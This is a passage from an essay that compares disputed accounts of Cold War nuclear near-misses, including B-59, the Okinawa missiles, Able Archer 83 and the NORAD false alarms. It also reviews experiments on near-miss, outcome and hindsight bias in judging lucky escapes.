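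The main source was Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on B-59. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes the submarine under water, with its batteries nearly flat and its compartments at 45 to 50°C. Duty officers were fainting, and explosions close to the hull felt like sledgehammer blows on a metal barrel. After about four hours, there was a stronger explosion than the earlier ones. Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff by radio, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting, "We're going to blast them now!"

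According to Orlov's text, Savitsky then "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. In this account, it is the captain who changes his mind. There is no mention of a vote or a veto, or of what either man advised.

Arkhipov's only known public statement on the incident is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, the year before he died. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the danger comes after B-59 has surfaced. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure where officers keep watch, and fired their cannons past the submarine. Standing instructions allowed a commander to use conventional weapons if attacked, so the outcome depended on whether he took the gunfire for an attack. Arkhipov said that the commander could have instinctively ordered an emergency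 dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at it or beside it.

Arkhipov credited the American plane's searchlights, rather than his own good sense, with preventing this. They came on one to three seconds before the first salvo and blinded everyone on the bridge. The commander "physically could not give any orders", and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was deliberately firing wide. On this account, the searchlights contributed to the danger but also delayed the commander until it had passed.

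Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave a third version in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the institute. The National Security Archive (2022) published the substance of the interview alongside a translation of Arkhipov's talk. According to Ketov, Savitsky did order an urgent dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so he couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called the captain back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

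A fourth version comes from Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59. The historian Serhii Plokhy used it in his book *Nuclear Folly*, and Peace News summarised it in an article correcting the paper's earlier tribute to Arkhipov. In this version, Savitsky gave the order twice, once under water and again after surfacing. The second time, he did get down to the control room. The signalling officer got stuck with his searchlight while following him. Arkhipov was still on the bridge when the destroyer USS Cony flashed an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, and he shouted down to stop the preparations.

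| Teller | Where he was | When the danger came | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, but not on the tower | Under water | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov | On the tower | After surfacing | Searchlights blinded the captain until he could see that the shots were missing |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing | A blocked stairway delayed Savitsky, and Arkhipov called him back |
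| Leonenko | On B-59, but not on the tower | Under water, then after surfacing | Savitsky changed his mind; later Arkhipov read the American signal |

Peace News suggests that these accounts may not contradict each other, since Savitsky could have lost his temper twice. That would reconcile Orlov's story with Leonenko's, but Leonenko and Ketov still disagree on whether the captain got below and whether the order reached anyone who could carry it out. They also differ on the man stuck in the stairway, who holds up the captain in Ketov's account but comes down behind him in Leonenko's, leaving Arkhipov above, in sight of the American lamp.

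Arkhipov was the best-placed witness and the most reticent. When he spoke in 1997, Savitsky was dead, and the National Security Archive describes Arkhipov as the only remaining eyewitness to what happened on the tower. The signalling officer must have seen some of it, but the institute's comparison includes nothing from him. Orlov, Ketov and Leonenko did not witness the exchange. Arkhipov was also speaking to defend the navy. He denounced the 1995 newspaper article that first published Orlov's story as part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the article's headline.

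Official papers from the time don't supply the missing evidence. In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow, which Arkhipov probably wrote. In it they complained at length about the American pursuit but didn't mention any incident on B-59. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Blanton said that Arkhipov had never denied Orlov's version, and took this as support for it. In the 1997 talk Arkhipov attacked the motives behind the article but didn't deny that the order was given. He had kept quiet about the episode for decades, though, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence for any particular version.

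The rule of three consents matters because, if it existed, the safeguard was a procedure rather than one person. Peace News says "we know" that Savitsky needed the agreement of both other officers, but gives no source. Savranskaya, who knows the Russian material better than almost anyone, has said that two officers would have had to confirm a nuclear launch. Yet neither Orlov's recollections nor Arkhipov's talk mentions such a rule, even though Arkhipov was explaining why the submarine had held its fire and quoted its instructions. The instruction he quoted covers only conventional weapons. Until someone produces the corresponding text for the nuclear torpedo, the rule is plausible but unproven. If there was no such rule, Arkhipov had no formal veto and could only influence the decision as a calm and senior colleague.

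Much of the story is still supported after the revision. American deck logs confirm the pursuit, the practice depth charges and the surfacing on the evening of 27 October. Several crew members independently reported, or later accepted, that there was an order to ready the nuclear torpedo, though the institute itself calls Orlov's depiction of the order "controversial".

The accounts of Orlov, Leonenko and the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, appeared years apart, so the later ones may have been influenced by the first. Arkhipov is a calming influence in Ketov's and Leonenko's versions, and Orlov's can fairly be read the same way. But his influence on the tower also depended on a blocked stairway, an American captain willing to apologise, a signalman to send the message and a Soviet captain willing to listen.

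B-59 may not have been the only dangerous submarine. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

### The launch order on Okinawa, October 1962

The third story has the thinnest evidence. In 1962 John Bordne was an airman on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule, where the US Air Force kept 32 Mace B cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. Ota (2015) reported Bordne's account for the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*. Tovish (2015) published a fuller version seven months later in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*.

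Bordne says that in the early hours of 28 October a routine radio broadcast to the missile crews ended with a coded order to launch, and that all the codes matched. His launch officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious. American forces were at DEFCON 2, the alert level one step below war, and a launch was supposed to require DEFCON 1. Three of the crew's four targets were not in Russia. Bassett asked for the broadcast to be repeated, hoping someone would notice a mistake, but he received the same order.

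Elsewhere on the island, a lieutenant whose targets were all in Russia told his crew to go ahead with the launch. Bassett ordered another officer to send two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without further authorization. Then Bassett telephoned the major who had sent the launch order and demanded that he either raise the alert level to DEFCON 1 or order a stand-down. The major broadcast a stand-down order. Bordne says that the major was later court-martialed and had to retire.

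Tovish acknowledged the account's weaknesses. Bordne had heard only Bassett's side of the telephone calls, Bassett had died in 2011, and Bordne's search for records had failed. One other veteran confirmed the account to Ota, but only anonymously. Two former colleagues whom Ota named remembered the fear of those days but had no direct knowledge of the order. Three days after Tovish's article appeared, The Intercept published *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015), a headline that omitted these caveats and credited only the captain. In Bordne's own telling, other launch officers also raised doubts, and crew members noticed that the major sounded bored while giving the launch order.

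Other missile veterans soon objected. Travis Tritten, a reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, wrote in emails published as *Okinawa near nuclear launch* that veterans of Bordne's squadron had told him the claims were false. Joe Perkins, who ran an association of former missile crews, had asked members likely to know and found nobody who believed the story.

George Mindling, who maintained the same type of missile in Germany and co-wrote a history of it, made the technical case in *Near Nuclear Launch*, a rebuttal from January 2016 that he posted online in 2025. He found no record that Pacific forces ever went to DEFCON 2. The only command he found at that level was Strategic Air Command, which did not control the Okinawa missiles. If he is right, the clue that first made Bassett suspicious was based on a mistake. Mindling also consulted Carlo Croce, a former launch officer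 on Okinawa, who said that crews received no mid-shift codes, had no launch keys and did not know their targets.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Croce served on the island from 1965 to 1966, and procedures could have changed by then. He called launch keys a feature of a different missile force, but Perkins remembered using two pouches and two keys on an earlier tactical missile. Larry Havemann, a veteran Ota interviewed, also recalled going to DEFCON 2. It is more troubling that Bordne's story grew. Mindling had known the account since about 2006 and left it out of his book for lack of corroboration. When he heard it again in 2015, it included the armed airmen and the partly opened launch doors, which he had not heard about before.

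Blair, the expert on nuclear command, supported publication and found the account plausible because he knew of other cases in which American crews had received real launch orders by mistake. He described two, from 1967 and the early 1970s, and in both the order failed the code check. These cases show that crews do get sent launch orders by mistake, but not that such an order ever passed every check, as Bordne says this one did.

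Later witnesses may not settle the matter. In *Help with validating historical events*, Bordne (2015) asked whether any former missile crews remembered the false order, but the appeal linked to news articles describing it, so anyone who came forward afterwards could have been remembering the articles. Official records would be better evidence. A court martial of a major should leave papers, so their absence counts against Bordne's account more than the omission from the Soviet report counts against the B-59 story. Classification could still explain the missing papers, and when Tovish wrote, the National Security Archive had a request for the files pending. Even Mindling allows that something out of the ordinary may have happened on that shift.

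If Bordne's account is true, Bassett has a stronger claim than Petrov to have prevented nuclear explosions. In that account, Bassett's crew had a valid order and working missiles, and at least one other crew was ready to obey, so a launch was close. The link between Petrov's alarm and a launch is weaker. But the alarm is beyond dispute, while the order to Bassett's crew may never have been given.

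### What records can settle

Historians have been most successful at establishing the order of events, the rules in force and who was present. Podvig used his knowledge of Soviet procedure to rule out a step that the popular story about Petrov depended on. Because historians know who stood on B-59's conning tower, they can tell which accounts of that moment are second-hand. More evidence may appear, since Russia has yet to declassify its papers on the submarine operation. The text of the nuclear torpedo's instructions would show whether Arkhipov had a veto.

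Like the chemical plant's log, these records can't show what would have happened otherwise. A written rule requiring three consents would show what authorization Savitsky needed, but not whether he would have obeyed the rule while enraged. If he had fired, the American response would have depended on decisions that President Kennedy never had to make. Archives are therefore better at weakening a claim that someone saved the world than at confirming one. The claim is true only if every step from the alarm to the war would have happened, so a historian can refute it by showing that one of them would not have.

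Secrecy helps explain why the stories centre on one person. When officials say nothing for decades, the first witness to speak usually shapes the story, and anyone who later tells it differently has to compete with the version people already know. The organisations also had reasons to withhold credit at the time. Petrov said he received no reward because his superiors would then have had to punish the people responsible for the faulty system. Bordne recalls Bassett warning his crew that if the order was a mistake and they didn't launch, "we get no recognition, and this never happened."

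Outsiders who eventually give credit need a person to give it to. Petrov received several prizes, which could not have been awarded to a rule about waiting for explosions. Many people who retell these stories also want to reduce the nuclear danger, as Tovish did when he ran a campaign for an international network of mayors. A story about one man's nerve makes their case more vividly than one about several layers of command. As Podvig put it, "who doesn't like a good story about avoiding an apocalypse?" This can affect which version spreads even when the people telling it are sincere.

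## Archives: war scares, false alarms and the part played by luck

Petrov and Arkhipov are famous for single decisions, but organisations also get credit for avoiding nuclear war, and they usually leave more records than one officer does. The most disputed case is Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In November 1983 it coincided with an unusual alert among Soviet forces. Some historians believe that Soviet commanders feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, and that an American general, Leonard Perroots, prevented an escalation by advising against an alert in response. Other historians believe there was no danger of escalation for him to prevent.

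### The dispute over Able Archer 83

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, makes the fullest official case that the scare was real. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It found that the Soviets had flown over 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, significantly more than in earlier years, and had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. It also found that they had suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to tell how worried they were because American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

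Much of the board's criticism was about method. In 1984 intelligence analysts had told the president that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the analysts should have set out several explanations and weighed how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. That is a good rule for deciding how careful to be, but it isn't evidence that Soviet leaders really feared imminent conflict.

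The historian Simon Miles makes the opposite case in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He mainly objects that Western evidence can't establish what Soviet leaders believed. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) also points out that the board had no access to original Soviet documents and interviewed no Soviet officials. The board relied heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram from 8 or 9 November that suggested Moscow feared a first strike, but nobody has found it in the archives.

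Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance, and wrote that the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. A Czechoslovak intelligence report gave the exercise barely more than a page. The Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Many accounts also blame Project RYaN, a KGB programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, but its staff did not finalise their list of warning signs until 1986.

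This is strong evidence that the top leadership did not expect an attack, but weaker evidence about the armed forces. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and several of Miles's witnesses were retired officers with little reason to admit that they had misread an exercise. One of his arguments also depends on uncertain dates. He says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario turned nuclear, and that frightened commanders would hardly have ended it then. But the board says Soviet aircraft were still grounded on 10 November, and elsewhere Miles gives 7 to 11 November as the period of simulated nuclear use.

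### What Perroots may have prevented

Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces Europe, described his part in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a memo he wrote as he was retiring. On 5 November he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were armed and 30 minutes from take-off. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, which suggested to his analysts that it was loading weapons it had never loaded before. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces. Perroots replied that the evidence did not justify raising it and that they should keep watching.

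If the board is right about Soviet fears, this advice may have prevented a dangerous exchange of alerts. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from an alert level called State Orange, which NATO forces were simulating at the time. A real American alert might have looked like the start of the attack. On Miles's account, Perroots correctly recognised a routine reaction to an exercise, and a different answer would probably have wasted some effort. The board's version also depends on Minter raising the alert if advised to and on Soviet commanders reacting violently. Perroots did not know how near war had been, or whether it had been a real possibility.

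*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) suggests that Leonard Perroots's "instinctual decision" may have ended the scare. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also attributed the decision to instinct, and called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots's own memo describes something closer to ordinary professional judgement: he consulted his analysts and found the evidence insufficient to justify raising the alert. In December he saw a second intercept report that the Soviet air army in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

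When the State Department published the memo in 2021, Miles replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that Perroots had judged correctly at the time. He argued that Gordievsky's claims later changed Perroots's mind, rather than any new information about what Soviet forces had done. The memo contradicts this second claim. The December report gave Perroots such information, and he spent the next six months warning colleagues about the episode, well before he saw Gordievsky's reporting in 1985. Perroots also noted that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert, so the evidence for the alert does not depend on Gordievsky, even if much of the evidence for fear in Moscow does.

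Other releases support the board's view without settling the question. The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents, including Politburo-level warnings about the risk of war from NATO's exercises in autumn 1983. These are harder for Miles to explain than general instructions to watch for an attack. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had quietly removed the Perroots memo and related papers from its official history, after courts allowed the CIA to withhold the original. The Archive republished them with a newly released CIA study of Soviet nuclear doctrine. That study describes a strong Soviet bias towards striking first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent, which fits poorly with Podvig's view that commanders would have waited for explosions. But the CIA authors wrote that they did not know how far the war scare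 reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

On this evidence, the alert was real and unusual, but the leadership probably did not believe an attack was coming. Perroots therefore deserves credit for not adding to a risk of unknown size, which is much less than preventing a war.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American records of false missile warnings are much better, because investigators could examine the equipment. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. David Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack and appeared at several command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the same NORAD computer system fed all the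 screens, so one fault could produce the same false warning on each of them, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers established that the alarm was false by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for simulating an attack had passed from a test into the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander still could not explain exactly how this had happened. NORAD then built a separate test site to keep such software away from the live system.

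The next alarms came from a faulty component. NORAD's computers continuously sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, as a way of checking that the lines worked. In 1980 a chip costing 46 cents began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros. On 28 May the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw 2,020 missiles for six seconds and took no action. On 3 June the false numbers lasted longer. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that night from declassified papers, which disagree on some details:

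| Time | Check or procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's warning display | Showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC's own alert procedure | Sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD's reading of the sensors | No launches; SAC's crews soon shut down their engines |
| 02:39 | First-level conference call | Officers at all the command posts thought the data were false |
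| 02:49 | Second-level conference call | Brought in senior commanders; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific |
| 02:54 | NORAD's formal "no" | The conference ended three minutes later |

The error appeared again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews to start their engines a second time, although everyone now knew that the system was producing false messages. The conference call ended within four minutes, but SAC took another 13 minutes to end its alert.

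The sensors showed no attack, and NORAD's officers reached the right conclusion almost at once. Podvig criticises how long it took anyone to act on this. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had direct data from some of the sensors, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. He sees no reasonable explanation for the second conference call on 3 June. Senate investigators said the duty officer called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig finds "way too generous". He accepts that starting the engines was a reversible precaution, but concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little when the procedures assume an attack could come at any minute and the checklist has no option for distrusting the machine.

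NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and changed the format of the message. These changes made a repeat less likely, but it is doubtful that anyone fully understood the fault. Podvig points out that displays also showed six and 9,000 missiles, which a chip inserting 2s doesn't explain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. The Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first major alarm. The GAO (1985) later found that NORAD had added redundant systems but still used incompatible computers.

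Even though these alarms are well documented, one story about them is doubtful. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when his military assistant reported a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Podvig connects the call with 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, but Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits November. Gates may have combined the two incidents.

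### Sound design or a narrow escape

After such alarms, officials could always point out that the error had been caught. A memo to Carter about the 1979 incident, published by the National Security Archive, said the system was designed to pass on warnings "properly and automatically". In 1985 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reassured readers that NORAD had needed only three minutes to recognise and correct the mistake.

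In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied false alarms and accidents in the American nuclear forces. He found that organisations tended to treat close calls as proof that their safeguards worked, blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator and leaving the design unchanged. He argued that this habit was itself a danger. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene.

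Sagan also showed that backup safeguards can create new dangers. In the 1960s SAC kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion close to the radar would have made commanders lose contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would have. The 1980 alarms are a less dramatic example, since the false numbers were in a message sent to check that the lines were working.

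The opposing view draws on high-reliability theory, which Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others developed by studying organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that organisations can run hazardous systems with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, build in redundancy, learn from mistakes and trust front-line staff to act. On this view, the 1980 alarms show that the system was well designed. The chip could not affect the sensors, the early responses were reversible, and NORAD launched no fighters in June, apparently because it had learned from November. Podvig's figures also support this view, since real signals such as missile tests led to between 1,500 and 2,000 first-level conferences a year, which officers handled routinely.

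Sagan would reply that the checks faced an easy test. He pointed out that officers could have been more willing to believe a false alarm if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The chance of a coinciding missile test can be roughly estimated. Fewer than 100 signals a year looked potentially threatening to North America, so if they were spread evenly, the chance of one occurring during a given 33-minute alarm was under 1%. A political crisis, however, could last for weeks and affect everyone's judgement at once.

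The evidence on learning supports Sagan. Before June 1980 NORAD had computer and communication errors two or three times a year but did not record them, so it could learn little from them. Some officials were worried, though. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of complacency in 1979. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter to expect further false alarms and called the situation "very serious", but he also promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step.

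Those safeguards also covered only one side. Reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect the American precautions and respond with their own. An unnamed defence official could only say, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." In 1983 Perroots had to consider the same problem from the other direction, when the precaution under discussion could itself have frightened the Soviets.

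### Saying what the luck was

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials leave too little room for luck and are overconfident about how far anyone can control a nuclear crisis. Every crisis so far has ended without nuclear war, so their history is easy to read as a series of successes for deterrence or good management. Pelopidas counts an escape as lucky if it did not depend on the controls that were supposed to prevent disaster, or if it depended on one of them failing.

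One objection to crediting luck is that it explains nothing unless someone says which chance events mattered. According to an essay from the Arms Control Association, the world was lucky to get through the Cold War's false alarms without a nuclear war. A sceptic can answer that the checks worked. The disagreement becomes useful only once those who credit luck name an event that could easily have gone differently and explain how the outcome would have changed.

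By that standard, the June 1980 alarms ended safely mainly because of engineering, not luck. Engineers had made the sensors independent of the computer that failed, so the sensors would have shown no attack whatever numbers the chip produced. Luck played some part, because the first false reading on 3 June was of submarine-launched missiles, the kind for which SAC had its own sensor data. If it had been of land-based missiles, SAC would have depended more on what NORAD told it.

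There is a stronger case for crediting luck in the Perroots incident. The intercept report about nuclear preparations in Poland came from a source too sensitive for quick distribution, and his command's intelligence centre did not receive such material at all. If the report had reached him on 5 November, he might have recommended the alert that he later feared could have led to disaster. Afterwards he arranged for the centre to receive these reports. That was sensible, but the earlier lack of access may have helped keep American forces off alert in 1983.

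## Experiments: how people judge a lucky escape

Perroots treated his lucky escape as a warning, but people in experiments often see one as a success, feel safer and take a bigger risk next time. Psychologists have found this near-miss bias in several laboratory tasks, but the evidence from real hazards is more mixed.

### Lucky managers and riskier choices

Much of the research follows *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), which defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since it excludes events in which a safeguard alone prevented failure. The definition suits experiments because a manager saved by chance has done nothing to earn a better rating than an unlucky one.

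In the first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. The NASA participants also treated the near miss like a success, which resembles the shuttle managers' mistake before the Challenger accident.

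The next studies examined what people do after reading about a near miss. Participants worked through a computer simulation in which they entered each day's operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. To separate the effect of near misses from the effect of the odds, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group a further paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option, which Dillon and Tinsley traced in their analysis to a lower sense of danger.

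To explain the result, Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk from calculated risk. Calculated risk is the probability of failure that someone would work out from the data, while felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems. After a near miss, felt risk fell, although people had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from mental association and the estimate from following rules. If so, someone can state the correct odds and still act as though the odds had improved.

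In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near miss can make people less or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. The experiments covered household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and the participants differed in how much they knew about the hazards. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who could see it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

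The same escape can often be described accurately as either a miss or a near disaster. When a tree falls a metre from a house, for example, it is true both that it missed the house and that it nearly crushed it. Whoever writes the first account can therefore influence how safe everyone else feels, and an organisation that wants credit for its safeguards has a reason to emphasise the miss.

*Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association for occupational health specialists, overstates the evidence when it says the research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates in Australia and England played a 400-round game. In each round, the player chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe.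 In the other two, each house had a 0.9% chance per round of being hit by a disaster, and the screen displayed the odds throughout.

When a disaster hit a player's own house, the share of players who moved in the next round rose by 53 percentage points in one risky village and 45 in the other. When it hit only the neighbours, the share rose by 14 and 8 points. Near misses made players more cautious, but the effect was small, about 0.3 standard deviations. A disaster in a different village made no difference.

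Some of this apparent caution did not reduce risk, because the figures include players who moved to another house in the same village, where the risk was identical. Even so, the near misses did not make players complacent on average. One likely reason is that the map showed the neighbours' houses blackened, so players could hardly miss that the disaster had almost reached them. If so, the game supports the 2012 experiments and contradicts only the broader claim that near misses generally reassure people.

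### Judging a decision by its result

The generous ratings for the lucky manager are an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result when that result is not evidence of how good the decision was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiment, in which 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

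The students knew the same probabilities as the physician, so the result told them nothing more about his thinking. Across seven matched pairs of cases, their ratings were 0.70 points higher when the result was good. The true effect may have been larger, because each student rated both versions of every case and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. These effects are large, but they come from a single scenario.

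Most participants also thought that outcomes should count. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave answers averaging above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said they should not. They still rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher, although the size of this effect is very uncertain because the group was so small. So for most of the sample, outcome bias was more a disagreement with decision analysts about what makes a decision good than a failure to follow their own standards.

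Neither experiment included a group that was told nothing about the outcome, so the results can't show whether people give extra credit for good luck, take credit away for bad luck, or do both. The difference matters for averted disasters because, if people only take credit away for bad luck, a lucky manager gets the same rating as before the outcome was known, and only the unlucky manager is judged unfairly.

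Aiyer and colleagues also asked how responsible the physician or patient was for the decision to go ahead, which bears more directly on credit. They expected higher ratings after a failure, but the average was 6.01 out of 7 after a success and 5.51 after a failure. The decision was the same in both cases, so the outcome changed how responsible people held the physician or patient for it. But success does not always increase the responsibility people assign, since Aiyer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people held a driver more responsible when an accident had severe consequences.

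The heart case has only one decision-maker, so it can't show how people would divide credit among a surgeon, an anaesthetist and an alarm. The experiments on Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility come closer. They suggest that people can allow for overlapping causes when an experimenter describes all of them, but someone reading about a real escape usually hears about only one or two.

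Baron and Hershey also found that people judge a decision partly by what would have happened otherwise. In their monetary gambles, participants rated the thinking behind a choice more highly when the option not chosen turned out badly. People can see how the other option in a gamble turned out, but somebody has to imagine a disaster that was averted. This result suggests that the worse they make it sound, the more credit the decision will receive.

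Baron and Hershey offer three possible reasons for outcome bias. First, judging decisions by their results is often sensible because observers seldom know everything the decision-maker knew, and people may keep the habit even when they do know. Second, a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. For example, a death on the operating table draws attention to the risks of surgery. Third, people may treat luck as a personal quality, as if some decision-makers could foresee what chance would bring. The experiments did not test this last idea, but it would help explain why stories of narrow escapes so often credit a hero.

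### What the danger looked like beforehand

Outcome bias can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of the odds, so that once they know what happened, they think it was more likely all along. In a well-known task described in GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, students read an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been. Four groups were each told that a different outcome was the real one, and a fifth group served as a comparison.

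*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) found that people who were told an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not the report was true. Being told also changed which facts they thought were relevant. They were largely unaware of these effects, and overestimated both how much they would have known without being told and how much other people had actually known.

Hindsight bias makes a safe outcome look inevitable. Petrov's reasons for doubting the satellite alarm seem stronger to readers who already know that it was false. The same bias may have influenced Podvig's certainty that some officer above Petrov would have recognised the error. Hindsight can also add to the preparedness paradox, because a danger that came to nothing seems smaller afterwards than it did at the time.

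Hindsight bias is modest but probably real. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work and one successful one. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability.

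The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues (2021), tested 890 people and appears in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. They also repeated a related experiment with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records an average effect of 0.40 for that experiment, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. That agreement is a better reason to believe in hindsight bias than the 1975 experiment alone.

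Researchers have had much less evidence that hindsight makes people overconfident later. In his dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) noted that psychologists had speculated about this for decades, but he knew of no empirical support and set out to provide it. Any account of complacency in which hindsight makes people overconfident, and overconfidence makes them careless, therefore has weak support for the link between hindsight and confidence.

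### When feeling safer is reasonable

A critic could say that the people in these experiments were reasoning well. A safe outcome is more likely if a system is sound than if it is weak, so the outcome is evidence of soundness, and ignoring it would also be a mistake.

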